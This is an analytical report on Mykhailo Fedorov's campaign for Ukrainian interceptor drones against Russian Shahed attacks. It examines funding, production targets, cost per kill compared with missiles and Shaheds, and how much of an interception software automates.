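# Mykhailo Fedorov and interceptor drones against Russian Shahed attacks

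## Fedorov's campaign for interceptor drones and the money behind it

A Shahed is an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that carries a warhead to its target and explodes there. Russia builds its own version, the Geran, and uses it to attack Ukrainian cities, industry and energy supply. The standard model has a propeller and is slow for an air weapon. *Are interceptor drones Ukraine's best option against Russia?* (Kunyzkyj, 2025) cites a speed of 200 to 300 kilometres an hour. Russia launches it alongside cheap decoy drones such as the Gerbera, which distract and exhaust the air defence.

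In 2025 these attacks outgrew the defence, first in number. Between 1 and 20 June Russia launched 3,681 Shaheds and decoys, by Kunyzkyj's count, or about 184 a day. A year earlier it had launched about 600 a month, or 20 a day. In July the average rose to 203 a day, with 728 on the heaviest day, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. The pace then stayed high. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) puts the mean for summer and autumn at about 175 a day and counts 5,131 launches in December, roughly two in five of them decoys.

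The drones were also flying too high for Ukraine's mobile gun crews, who find them by sound, then by eye and with thermal cameras. The crews' fire is effective only up to about one kilometre. By June the drones were coming in at about two, air force spokesman Yuriy Ihnat told Kunyzkyj. Interceptor missiles reach that height easily, but they are expensive, and Ukraine needs the few it has against Russian cruise and ballistic missiles.

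Interceptor drones are meant to fill the gap. They are small, fast drones that ram another drone in the air or explode beside it, steered by a pilot on the ground who watches the picture from the drone's camera. Ukrainian units flew them against Russian reconnaissance drones well before the government set up a programme for them. One air-defence regiment started using them in mid-2024 and got most of them from charities, according to Reuters' *Ukraine Turns to Interceptor Drones As Cheap Shield Against Russian Attacks* (2025). The largest of these charities, Come Back Alive, was supplying 90 military units by August 2025. Much of the first money for interceptors therefore came from private donations.

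Mykhailo Fedorov promoted interceptor drones from inside the government. In the first half of 2025 he was deputy prime minister and minister of digital transformation. On 17 July he became first deputy prime minister and kept the digital portfolio, according to UNN's *Fedorov became the new Minister of Defense* (2026). As digital minister, he gave political backing to Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, which gives developers grants, tests their prototypes and helps them reach military buyers. Parliament made him defence minister on 14 January 2026, according to the Verkhovna Rada of Ukraine (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him on 15 July 2026 during a change of the whole cabinet and gave no public reason at the time, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up*. By October he was in the private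 sector, developing his own interceptor, according to Texty.org.ua (2026) in *Новий український перехоплювач уже збиває реактивні дрони*.

In the second half of 2025, when deliveries of interceptors rose sharply, Denys Shmyhal ran the defence ministry that bought them. Fedorov could pay for prototypes and argue publicly for interceptors, but he did not sign the large orders until 2026.

### What he said, and when

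Fedorov began by promoting missiles rather than interceptor drones. At a defence-technology forum in February 2025, he called for "inexpensive, small missiles" that could shoot down Shaheds, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Low-Cost Missiles to Intercept Shahed Drones*. He also announced at the forum that nineteen Ukrainian companies had joined Brave1's grant programme for missiles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine funds 19 domestic missile developers* (2025).

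By the summer his emphasis had moved to drones. On 11 July, at the Ukraine Recovery Conference in Rome, an interviewer asked him whether interceptors could cope with 700 to 1,000 Russian drones a day. He replied that they were "currently the most effective response", according to UNITED24 Media's *Control War Drones From Any City?* (2025). He said he could only repeat the president's statement that a solution existed and that more than one company was scaling it up. He did not claim that interceptors were effective against the faster, jet-powered Shaheds, but said companies were working on countering them and on flying in cloud. In RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine readies tech response to Russia's Shahed drone onslaught* (2025), he named scale as the remaining challenge, with the first contracts already in place and foreign partners helping.

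The sweeping statements that month came from Zelensky. Euromaidan Press' *Russia plans to drown Ukraine in 1,000 drones a day* quotes him as saying in Rome on 10 July that Russia was planning for 700 to 1,000 drones a day and that "we will shoot down everything". He also requested 1,000 interceptors a day and appealed for 6 billion dollars. Fedorov qualified his own claim with the word "currently", and said in the same interview that his team might now turn from Shaheds to problems at the front.

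In the following months he backed several approaches. As first deputy prime minister he presented a system from the company MaXon that releases interceptors from a carrier already in the air. It was then in combat trials in the Kyiv and Chernihiv regions, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Company Tests Air-Launched Drone Interceptors*. In November he returned to missiles, announcing that 18 developers had sent Brave1 proposals for anti-aircraft missiles against drones, as reported in Militarnyi's *Four Ukrainian Developers of Ballistic Missiles Apply for Grants from Brave1*. At the start of December, in Censor.net's *EU to give first grants to Ukrainian firms for interceptor drones*, he described a round of European grants for radars and for interceptors faster than 450 kilometres an hour. Intercepting an ordinary Shahed does not require that speed, so the requirement makes sense as a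 response to the jet-powered variant, a problem he had left open in July.

As defence minister, Fedorov argued more strongly for interceptor drones but did not rely on them alone. Missiles had remained part of his plans since February 2025. In 2026 he told journalists that he also wanted to make interceptor missiles cheaper and more numerous before Russia began using jet-powered Shaheds in large numbers, Militarnyi reported.

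Taken together, Fedorov's statements form an argument with four premises. An interceptor costs far less than a missile and also less than the Shahed it destroys. Ukrainian industry can build interceptors in very large numbers. Software can take over a growing part of the pilot's work, although in Rome he thought full autonomy for drones was "probably a matter of years". And interceptors bring down enough Shaheds to matter. These premises depend on one another. A few hundred cheap interceptors would do little against 175 drones a day, and tens of thousands would need either enough pilots or software that makes the pilot's job easier. Later sections examine cost, automation and effectiveness, while this one assesses production as far as the published figures allow.

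### The money

Fedorov's own grant program, Brave1, was small. He told UNITED24 Media that by July 2025 it had awarded a little over 2.2 billion hryvnias, about 53 million dollars, for weapons of every kind. By January 2026 it had awarded more than 730 grants worth 2.6 billion hryvnias, according to The Public's *Mykhailo Fedorov appointed Minister of Defence of Ukraine*. The average grant was about 3.6 million hryvnias, or somewhat under 90,000 dollars, which would cover a prototype and its trials but not a fleet.

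While Fedorov promoted interceptor drones, his Brave1 cluster was also spending heavily on the alternative, small air-defence missiles. Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said that six companies received over a billion hryvnias in the second half of 2025 for these missiles and their launchers, seeker heads and radars (LB.ua, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the grant totals, which rose by only about 0.4 billion hryvnias between July and January. The missile money may have been counted separately, or recorded later, since Brave1 signed the last of those contracts in January 2026.

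Fedorov and the European Commission also launched a fund in Rome, BraveTech EU, which was to start with 50 million euros from each side. The fund was for start-ups in general, and a committee had yet to choose its priorities, though defence against drones was likely to be one. In November, NATO (2025) announced its own programme, with Brave1 as the Ukrainian coordinator.

The EU4UA Defence Tech programme was much smaller but funded interceptors directly. The EEAS's *EU4UA Defence Tech* lists a total budget of 3.3 million euros, a first round for high-speed interceptors and radars, and grants of up to 150,000 euros, twice the usual Brave1 maximum. Fedorov said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Brave1, BRDO launch grant program for high-speed interceptors, radars* (2025) that up to 12 companies could win, so the first round could cost at most 1.8 million euros. Later rounds in 2026 were to offer 75,000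 and then 33,000 euros per project.

Actual production required much larger sums, and the announcements of 2025 were mostly promises. In June Zelensky said that Germany was ready to finance interceptor production and that Canada would support it, but the Office of the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Is Already Using Interceptors to Shoot Down Shahed Drones* (2025) gives no amount for either country. On 3 July the defence ministry signed a memorandum with Swift Beat, an American company led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Zelensky spoke of "hundreds of thousands of drones" that year and more the next. The Office of the President of Ukraine's *Memorandum Between Ukraine and the U.S. Company Swift Beat, LLC* (2025) shows that interceptors were the main component but that the agreement covered several types of drone, so his figure is not for interceptors alone. The memorandum was also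 only a statement of intent, although Zelensky called it a contract.

It is unclear what Zelensky's appeal for $6 billion was meant to cover. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Production of interceptor drones kicked off*, he said on 24 July that four companies were producing interceptors well and that ten would be able to, but that the newcomers had built only single drones and lacked money. He said the whole effort urgently needed $6 billion. Three days earlier, Shmyhal had asked allies for the same amount to close Ukraine's entire shortfall in weapons production for 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine seeks $6 billion to close weapons production gap, prioritising drone interceptors* (2025). Shmyhal's version is more plausible. At a thousand interceptors a day for a year, or 365,000 in total, $6 billion would be more than $16,000 for each, over three times the price of about $5,000 that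 the Ukrainian military was quoting that summer. Unless Zelensky had several years in mind, or was including radars and crews, the sum was for more than interceptors.

### A thousand a day

The target was worded in more than one way. On 25 July Zelensky told manufacturers, "Our request is for 1,000 interceptors per day", which the Office of the President of Ukraine's *President Meets with Interceptor Drone Manufacturers* (2025) presents as a volume of production. In an address the same day, according to his office, he spoke of an approved plan to reach 500 to 1,000. *Zelenskyy tasks Ukrainian manufacturers with producing 1,000 interceptor drones per day* (Romanenko, 2025) describes the target as the ability to deploy at least 1,000 a day. Whether the target was met therefore depends on whether one counts interceptors built, delivered to units or launched against Shaheds.

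The number of makers grew quickly from the four Zelensky counted in June. In November Shmyhal announced serial production of the Octopus, an interceptor the armed forces had developed, with three licensed producers and eleven more preparing their lines, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Octopus interceptor drone goes into serial production* (2025). Britain planned to add about 2,000 Octopus drones a month, UNN's *Ukraine and Great Britain launch joint production of interceptor drones* reported. By December the defence ministry's procurement agency had contracts with more than ten manufacturers, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Nearly 950 anti-Shahed interceptor drones per day*.

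Volume increased more slowly. At the end of October, three months after setting the target, Zelensky promised 500 to 800 interceptors a day for November. The first delivery figure near the target dates from 18 December, when Shmyhal said the agency was delivering an average of nearly 950 a day that month (ArmyInform, *Almost 950 per day*, 2025). On 7 January the ministry gave a much higher average of over 1,500 a day for December and January (Hubina, *Ukrainian troops now receive over 1,500 interceptor drones per day*, 2026).

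The lower figure covers the agency's own contracts, while the higher one appears to include other channels, such as DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace where units order for themselves and through which they had received some 7,000 smaller interceptors. Those 7,000 account for only part of the difference. If deliveries really ran at 950 a day until 17 December, the ministry must have handed over nearly 2,000 a day in the next three weeks to raise the average to 1,500. That is possible at the end of a budget year, but it would be a peak rather than a steady rate. The marketplace interceptors are also meant for reconnaissance drones and other targets near the front, so the ministry's label of "anti-Shahed drones" does not fit the whole total well.

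Ukraine built 100,000 interceptors in 2025, and more than 20 companies worked in the field, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). That averages about 270 a day. At the ministry's two rates, December's deliveries alone would total between 29,000 and 47,000. The annual figure is roughly consistent with those rates if most of the output came late in the year.

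By the ministry's count, deliveries reached a thousand interceptors a day around the turn of the year, about five months after Zelensky asked for that number. Deliveries under the procurement agency's contracts alone fell just short in December. These figures don't show that the forces could launch a thousand interceptors a day. In late October they were already short of people. A deputy commander who coordinated four air-defence units north of Kyiv told the Kyiv Independent in *One critical shortage keeps Ukraine’s interceptor drones from blocking out Russia’s Shaheds* that only one of them was in training. In the same article, Yuriy Kasianov, who had led a team flying long-range strike drones, said an effective defence with interceptors was impossible because each needs an experienced operator, a team and a radar station. Later deliveries and use suggest that "impossible" was too strong,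 but he was right about what each interceptor needs.

Fedorov made larger claims for 2026 but gave fewer figures. On 27 April, by then the minister responsible, he said that the forces had already received twice as many interceptors under the agency's contracts as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025’s interceptor drones in just four months* (2026). He did not give the 2025 total. If the agency delivered only December's 29,000 or so that year, twice that by late April means about 500 a day; if it delivered nearly everything that Ukraine built in 2025, the rate was about 1,700. The doubling is a real increase over a full year's supply, but it does not prove that deliveries stayed at a thousand a day through the winter. The forces also received interceptors through the marketplace and through a bonus scheme in which units earn points for confirmed hits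 and spend them on equipment. At another briefing, Fedorov said that supply had grown 2.6-fold in four months, again without giving a starting figure, as UNN's *Supply of interceptor drones to combat "Shaheds" has increased 2.6 times* reported.

The contract figures don't list interceptors separately either. In the first half of 2026 the agency signed orders for drones worth 333.6 billion hryvnias, twice as much as a year before, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). That sum covers drones of every kind, and the largest share went to the small attack drones that both armies use at the front.

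Factories' capacity to build interceptor drones seems to have far exceeded purchases. In January the Security Council reported an eightfold increase, without giving the starting or final figure. By April, according to Euromaidan Press's account of Fedorov's statement, production was two to three times what the forces needed, though "needs" may mean only what they had the money and crews to take. Even so, a surplus of that size is a large change from July 2025, when Zelensky complained that ten willing companies had built single machines.

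Fedorov was right about production of the 2025 interceptor, which was meant for propeller-driven Shaheds. Russia's newer jet-powered drones fly at up to 650 kilometres an hour and require a different interceptor. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of parliament's defence committee, said in September 2026 that Ukraine could design one but that building it cheaply in quantity was a major hurdle, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026). A month earlier Fedorov, by then out of office, had visited a company whose jet-powered interceptor could exceed 600 kilometres an hour. It was in combat trials and did not yet have a confirmed kill, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet Shaheds with a 600-kph interceptor*.

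## Whether interceptor drones are cheaper than the drones they destroy

Officials who call interceptors cheap may be comparing them with the missile that would otherwise bring the Shahed down, the Shahed itself, or the damage the Shahed would have done. An interceptor can cost less than one of these but more than another.

On 27 April 2026, Fedorov said anti-Shahed drones were "hundreds of times cheaper than missile systems" and dozens of times cheaper than Shaheds, according to RBC-Ukraine. In May he called the build-up "a cheaper, faster and scalable response" to mass attacks but gave no figure, according to LB.ua's *Fedorov says interception rate of Shahed drones has doubled in four months* (2026). Zelensky compared the interceptor with the Shahed in Ukrainska Pravda's *Zelenskyy reveals cost and efficiency rate of interceptor drones* (2025) and with a Patriot missile in Interfax-Ukraine's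 *Ukraine spends $10,000 to shoot down a drone* (2026). The military's Unmanned Systems Forces compared it only with a missile, putting the interceptor at $5,000 and the missile at up to $1 million, as Kunyzkyj reported. Soldiers are more likely to talk about the damage interceptors prevent. "Every destroyed target is something that did not hit our homes," the commander of one interceptor unit said in Naharnet's *Ukraine deploys low-cost drones to counter Russian attacks*.

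### What the weapons cost

In July 2025 the cheapest interceptor on Brave1's marketplace, the Chaika, cost about $950, and another model, the ZigZag, cost about $3,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Can Ukraine’s $ 1,000 drones really beat Russia’s $ 35,000 Shaheds?* Zelensky said interceptors cost $3,500 to $5,000 in October 2025 and $3,000 to $5,000 in March 2026. Hanna Hvozdiar, an adviser to Fedorov, put the average at up to $3,000 in April 2026, according to Levytska's *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones* (2026).

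Charities have paid less than the prices Zelensky gave. In March 2026 Come Back Alive reported buying 86 Sting interceptors for 8.31 million hryvnias, or about $2,200 each. The charity had earlier delivered 55 interceptors with Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau (NABU), at nearly the same price of about 91,000 hryvnias each, based on figures in NABU's *1129th Anti-Aircraft Missile Regiment receives 55 interceptor drones*. So $4,000, the middle of Zelensky's latest range, is a cautious estimate of an interceptor's price.

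Western air defense missiles cost far more than interceptor drones. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington that covers attacks up to December 2024, puts a NASAMS missile at slightly over $1 million and a Patriot missile at over $3 million. Euromaidan Press puts a missile for the German IRIS-T system at $430,000.

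The price of a Shahed is much less certain. Estimates run from $20,000 to well over $100,000, partly because they measure different things, such as the import price, the factory cost or the programme cost. Hackers published what they said were files from an Iranian front company, and The War Zone's *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?* sets out the prices in them. According to the files, Iran first asked Russia for $375,000 a drone and settled for $193,000 in an order of 6,000. They also give a projected unit cost of $48,800 once Russia made almost all the parts itself, or $165,500 with the technology transfer included.

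Estimates of a Shahed's cost also vary by date. Ukrainian intelligence sources told CNN that Russia paid about $200,000 per drone in 2022 and about $70,000 in 2025, after it moved to mass production, according to UNN's *Russia wants to produce over 6,000 "Shaheds" per month*. Russia has simplified some parts, such as the engine, but other changes raise the price, as Terzi and Khomovska note in their study of Ukraine's air defence. The lowest estimates look doubtful. The War Zone points out that the German engine Iran copied for the Shahed sells for $12,000 to $17,000, which would leave little of a $20,000 budget for the rest of the drone.

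CSIS put the cost of a Shahed at $35,000, halfway between the lowest estimate and the commonly cited $50,000. This is a reasonable working figure, and CSIS considered it conservatively high, but it is not based on a new costing of the parts. In October 2025, Zelensky gave a figure of more than $100,000, well above the $70,000 that Ukrainian intelligence sources gave for that year. His higher figure makes interceptors look cheaper by comparison.

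Decoys cost far less than Shaheds. An executive at General Cherry, a Ukrainian interceptor maker, told Naharnet that the drones its products destroy cost between $10,000 and $300,000. The $10,000 figure can serve as an estimate for a decoy, though he did not say which type of drone costs that much.

### Cost per kill

Cost per kill is total spending on interception divided by the number of targets destroyed. It accounts for interceptors that miss, whereas a comparison of unit prices assumes that every one hits. If the only spending is on interceptors, and each flight uses one up, cost per kill is the interceptor's price divided by its success rate. For a $4,000 interceptor, that is about $6,700 at the official success rate of just over 60 per cent and about $13,300 at 30 per cent.

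| Target | Price of target | Target's price against cost per kill, at 60% | The same, at 30% | Success rate at which the advantage disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed, CSIS estimate | $35,000 | 5.2 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 11% |
| Shahed, Ukrainian intelligence estimate for 2025 | $70,000 | 10.5 to 1 | 5.2 to 1 | 6% |
| Decoy | $10,000 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 40% |
| Average drone in a raid, one third decoys | $26,700 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 15% |

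Interceptors remain cheaper than the real Shaheds they destroy even when many interceptors fail. Against decoys, their cost advantage is slight at a 60 per cent success rate and disappears at 30 per cent. Air Force Times reported in March 2026 that decoys make up roughly a third of Russia's mass attacks, so a mixed raid is the most realistic case.

Fedorov's claim that interceptors are "dozens of times" cheaper than a Shahed overstates the difference. Four days earlier, his own adviser had put a Shahed at up to $50,000 and an interceptor at up to $3,000, a ratio of about 17 to 1 if every interceptor hits. A $2,200 Sting against a $70,000 Shahed gives 32 to 1 on unit prices, but at a 60 per cent success rate the ratio falls to 19 to 1. It would have been safer to say "several times cheaper", which is still a strong claim.

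Zelensky's figures already allow for misses, or at least for sending more than one interceptor. In October he spoke of using two or three per Shahed, and in March he put the cost of shooting one down at about $10,000. At that price, a $35,000 Shahed costs 3.5 times as much as shooting it down. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building drone tsunami in 2026* (2026) reports his planning figure of 2,000 to 3,000 interceptors for 1,000 Russian drones a day. At $10,000 per drone shot down, that would come to around $10 million a day.

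The cost per kill is higher when failed attempts are counted. Euromaidan Press found that in the summer of 2025 crews sometimes needed five interceptors to destroy one Shahed, at a total cost of $10,000 to $25,000. The success rate fell from 70 per cent in good conditions to 20 or 30 per cent when aborted missions were included. Air Force Times reported that interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 drones of various types. If every sortie had used up a $4,000 interceptor, each kill would have cost about $16,800. That is probably too high, because a pilot who finds no target may be able to bring the interceptor back. Even $16,800 is less than half of CSIS's price for a Shahed.

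### What the charities' accounts add

Unit prices leave out the radars, vehicles, radios and trained crews. Come Back Alive's accounts include some of these costs. Its first 1,000 kills, reached in early 2025, cost 230 million hryvnias ($5.5 million), according to the Kyiv Post. That is $5,500 each. The money also bought pickup trucks, communications, power supplies and night optics, and helped equip 55 units, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Downs 1,000 Russian UAVs Under Come Back Alive Project*.

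In June 2025 the foundation's consultant Taras Tymochko gave a similar figure in Ukrainska Pravda's *A new recipe against Russian Shahed drones* (2025). He divided the cost of all the equipment handed over by the number of drones downed and got 245,000 hryvnias (about $5,870) per drone, down from 300,000 the previous autumn. He called the calculation very rough. By August the foundation reported downing over 3,000 drones worth $195 million, more than a dozen times what it had spent, according to Reuters. It had therefore spent at most about $16 million, or $5,400 per drone downed.

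These figures agree well with the calculated $6,700, but many of the targets were reconnaissance drones, which are slower than Shaheds and often worth more. The average target in the August total was worth about $65,000. If all the targets had been $35,000 Shaheds, the return would have been about 6.5 to 1 instead of 12 to 1. In June, the foundation had valued its first 2,000 or so kills at about $75,000 each, and the average fell as its targets shifted towards Shaheds and decoys.

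The foundation's later claim is harder to accept as a full account. In February 2026 Tymochko said in ArmyInform's *The “Dronopad” Project to Scale Up to 50,000 Downed Russian Drones* (2026) that every hryvnia invested inflicted 20 in direct losses. If the average target was still worth $65,000, that implies a cost of about $3,250 per kill, including vehicles and training. Experienced crews may explain part of the improvement. But the foundation counts only what it gave, and by then the state was delivering interceptors in large numbers. A unit using state interceptors with the foundation's trucks and optics would add kills to the total without adding the cost of the interceptors. The foundation's method also excludes soldiers' pay.

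The Prytula Foundation's figures, cited by Terzi and Khomovska, suggest an even higher return: 281 interceptors worth about $450,000 downed 258 drones worth about $25 million, a ratio of 55 to 1. The cost includes only the interceptors, and the targets averaged nearly $97,000 each. At $35,000 per target, the ratio would be 20 to 1. The record also implies that more than nine in ten interceptors downed a drone, far above the official success rate, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary crew would achieve against Shaheds.

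Fixed costs per kill are highest for new or idle crews. Tymochko said that a beginner might need ten drones to bring down one target. At $4,000 each, ten drones cost $40,000, more than CSIS's price for a Shahed. On average, Come Back Alive's first 55 units each received about $100,000 worth of equipment and shot down 18 drones. If a unit in a quiet sector had the same equipment but shot down only two drones, the equipment would have cost about $50,000 per kill.

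Such units are hard to avoid, because interceptors have a short range and Russia can choose its route. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*, a commentary from a British defence institute, warns that covering the whole possible front of an attack would take thousands of interceptors and would no longer be cheap. Ukraine avoids this by shooting down some of the drones at a time as they cross hundreds of kilometres of its territory. More money could not quickly fix some shortages. In mid-2025, for example, one Ukrainian factory's radars had a 13-month waiting list.

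### The comparison with missiles

Interceptors are cheaper than Western missiles, but official statements differ widely on the size of the gap. At $6,700 a kill, an interceptor costs about 150 times less than a NASAMS missile and 450 times less than a Patriot missile, even if every missile hits. Fedorov's claim of "hundreds of times" is fair for Patriot but slightly overstated for NASAMS. It does not hold for the new cheap interceptor missiles, which Hvozdiar priced at $20,000 to $30,000.

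The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine made a much weaker claim in January 2026, that downing a Shahed with an interceptor costs over 25 times less than with a Western missile. If it meant a $1 million missile, the interceptor kill could cost up to $40,000, which is more than CSIS's price for the Shahed. With a $3 million Patriot missile, the ceiling is $120,000. The ceiling would fall to $6,700 only if the missile cost about $167,000, far less than even an IRIS-T. The Council may have included crews and radars or just chosen a safe minimum, but either way its ratio cannot show that an interceptor kill costs less than a Shahed. One air-defence regiment estimated an even smaller saving, telling Reuters that an interceptor could down a reconnaissance drone for about a fifth of what a missile would cost.

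All these ratios use a missile as the alternative, but Ukraine often had other options. CSIS notes that it also used heavy machine guns and false satellite-navigation signals, both relatively cheap. However, RUSI says the mobile gun crews required some 50,000 people. For Shaheds flying above the guns' reach, a missile was the main alternative.

The scarcity of Patriot missiles is the stronger argument for interceptors. According to UNN, Zelensky said at a press conference that the United States made 50 to 60 Patriot missiles a month. Even with unlimited money, Ukraine could not have bought enough of them to counter the 5,131 Shaheds and decoys Russia launched in December 2025. RUSI describes how Russia overwhelmed a Patriot system with 75 Gerans in succession, damaging it even though the defenders shot down 73. At $35,000 each, all 75 would have cost about $2.6 million, less than one Patriot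 missile.

Patriot is also the only system that has consistently stopped ballistic missiles over Ukraine, according to Terzi and Khomovska. They describe a rule that crews should use the least capable weapon that will do the job and keep expensive missiles for targets nothing else can reach. Fedorov made the same argument in April, saying that interceptor drones freed missile defences to deal with missiles, as Euromaidan Press reported. A saved missile may be worth much more than its price. But interceptor drones can only slow the use of Patriot missiles. By late July 2026 Ukraine had almost run out of them and had failed to stop recent ballistic attacks on Kyiv, according to Axios (2026), and the war with Iran had drawn down American supplies.

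### Damage prevented, and what Russia can afford

To a crew defending a power station, the price of the incoming drone matters little. In January 2023, when Ukraine was using costly missiles against Shaheds, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War argued that shooting one down was still cheaper than rebuilding a power station (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2023).

CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* describes how the American destroyer *Gravely* stopped an anti-ship missile in the Red Sea with gun rounds that probably cost less than the missile. To use them, the ship, worth about $2 billion, had to let the missile come within a mile. A more expensive interception can therefore be worth the money when the cheaper one adds risk.

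At a 30 per cent success rate, destroying a $10,000 decoy costs about $3,300 more than the decoy is worth. But decoys are hard to tell from Shaheds at first and often carry smaller explosive charges, according to Euromaidan Press' *Missiles can't stop them all*. Letting one through could cost far more than $3,300.

Russia's economy is nearly ten times the size of Ukraine's, according to Air Force Times, so Russia will not necessarily run out of money first. Relative to the size of each economy, spending $6,700 burdens Ukraine about as much as spending $67,000 burdens Russia, and that is almost twice what CSIS thinks Russia pays for a Shahed. Foreign aid reduces Ukraine's share of the expense, but a five-to-one advantage in dollars is not enough to make the exchange ruinous for Russia.

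CSIS also estimated what Russia spends per target struck. About 90 per cent of the Shaheds in its data failed to reach their targets, so each target struck took roughly ten drones, or $350,000. The most cost-effective missile, which CSIS thought could be the Kh-22, cost around $1 million per target. On those figures, drones would lose their cost advantage only if fewer than about 3.5 per cent got through. By Fedorov's own count, Ukraine's air defences of all kinds stopped 89.9 per cent of drones in March 2026, up from 80.2 per cent in December. That roughly doubled Russia's cost for each drone that got through, but only brought it back to about the level CSIS had calculated. CSIS adds that its data mix Shaheds with decoys, so the real ones may be better value for Russia than the $350,000 suggests.

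A favourable cost exchange also doesn't prevent damage from the drones that get through. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* found that Russia raised its launches from about 130 a week before September 2024 to a peak of about 1,100 within six months. Ukraine still stopped most of them, but hits reached about 110 a week, nearly ten times the previous year's average.

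## What is automated in an interception and what the operator decides

A pilot can fly only one interceptor at a time. Kunyzkyj reported that in June 2025 a trainee at a Kyiv drone school needed about a month to learn to control a drone at high speed. A year later, Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times article *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* that the manufacturer SkyFall could make 50,000 interceptors a month. Training enough skilled pilots was the bigger challenge, and those Ukraine had were on duty around the clock.

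Mass attacks make the shortage worse. On the heaviest day in July 2025, Russia launched 728 drones. Zelensky allowed for two or three interceptors per Shahed, so engaging them all would have taken roughly 1,500 to 2,200 flights, each steered by a pilot from launch to impact. A pilot can fly several times in a night, but can't engage several drones that arrive together, or any that pass out of range. Fedorov's case therefore depends on better software as well as higher production.

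Software might also make each flight more likely to succeed. In 2025 trials, the Kyiv start-up MaXon Systems found that piloted interceptors did well with a skilled pilot in good weather but much worse in adverse conditions, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine's autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026). CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that one or two attack drones with autonomous navigation are often enough for a target, where units once needed eight or nine drones. Those drones don't chase targets through the air, so the figures are weak evidence about intercepting Shaheds. A similar gain for interceptors would lower the cost per kill and the demand for pilots.

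### The stages of an interception

An interception runs from detecting the Shahed to hitting it, with an option to cancel before impact. The table compares who or what acts at each stage for three interceptors: the piloted type of 2025, one with terminal guidance (automatic steering in the last stretch of flight, once the target is locked), and MaXon's 2026 design. MaXon's interceptor takes off from the ground. The company had shelved the air-launched concept it was developing in 2025.

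| Stage | Piloted, 2025 | With terminal guidance | MaXon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar and crew | Radar and crew; closer in, software marks the target on the pilot's screen | Radar, which feeds the operator's display |
| Choice of target | Crew | Crew | Operator, on the display |
| Launch | Crew | Crew | Operator presses a button; software flies the drone to a waiting height |
| Flight to the target | Pilot | Pilot | Software, on the operator's command |
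| Recognition and lock | Pilot, by eye | Software, after the pilot confirms the target | Software |
| Final approach | Pilot | Software; the pilot keeps some controls | Software |
| Option to cancel | Pilot steers away | Depends on the model | Operator, until impact |

The first column describes interceptors like those the 7th Air Assault Corps flew in September 2025. The corps' operators steered them using video goggles, and automatic target acquisition was still only planned, according to the corps' *50% More Shahed Drones Shot Down in the Corps' Area of Responsibility* (2025).

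Terminal guidance uses machine vision, software that recognises an object in a camera image and follows it as it moves. Manufacturers divide the work between the software and the pilot in slightly different ways. On the LITAVR, made by the Ukrainian company F-Drones, the software highlights a target, the operator confirms it by eye and presses a button, and the drone flies to the target by itself. The pilot can still control the thrust and set off the charge, according to Censor.net's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* (2026). Every LITAVR built since March 2026 has the system, and the company avoided raising the price only by accepting a lower profit.

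The pilot of SkyFall's P1-Sun makes one more decision. In a demonstration Varenikova described, the software detected a replica Shahed long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer until the shape was clear, set the software to follow it and let go of the controls. The interceptor closed in, and the pilot pressed another button to order the strike.

In both models the pilot still has to bring the interceptor near the Shahed. The head sergeant of an anti-drone platoon told the Ukrainian outlet Defender Media that this is the harder part, according to Defence Blog's summary of the outlet's interviews. Terminal guidance may raise the success rate, but it hardly reduces the number of pilots needed against a mass attack, because each is busy for most of the flight.

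MaXon's design automates the flight as well. The operator presses a button, and the drone climbs to a set height and waits. The operator then selects a Shahed on the display and presses Start. The software flies the drone to the target, recognises the Shahed and steers the drone into it, though the operator can choose the speed and manner of the approach.

### From "a matter of years" to 95 per cent

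In the summer of 2025, Fedorov told UNITED24 Media in Rome that artificial intelligence was already helping to interpret images, target the enemy and correct the flight of small attack drones. He said the next goal was for an operator to control a drone at the front from any city in Ukraine. Full autonomy would come later and was "probably a matter of years".

Five weeks earlier, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) had found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using drones with artificial intelligence or machine learning at scale. Drones with machine vision could hold a target but needed human help to tell targets apart. One Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" after almost two years of tests. These findings are compatible with Fedorov's account, because he was listing tasks the software already did, while the institute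 was judging how widely the armies used such drones. Both Fedorov and the institute considered full autonomy some way off.

In The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), Fedorov said Ukraine was trying to stimulate "every stage of autonomy" and needed to buy more autonomous drones. According to the article, drones under full human control were still far more common, and no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission. A captain in charge of new technology at a National Guard brigade, along with other technicians, described AI-equipped weapons as brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control.

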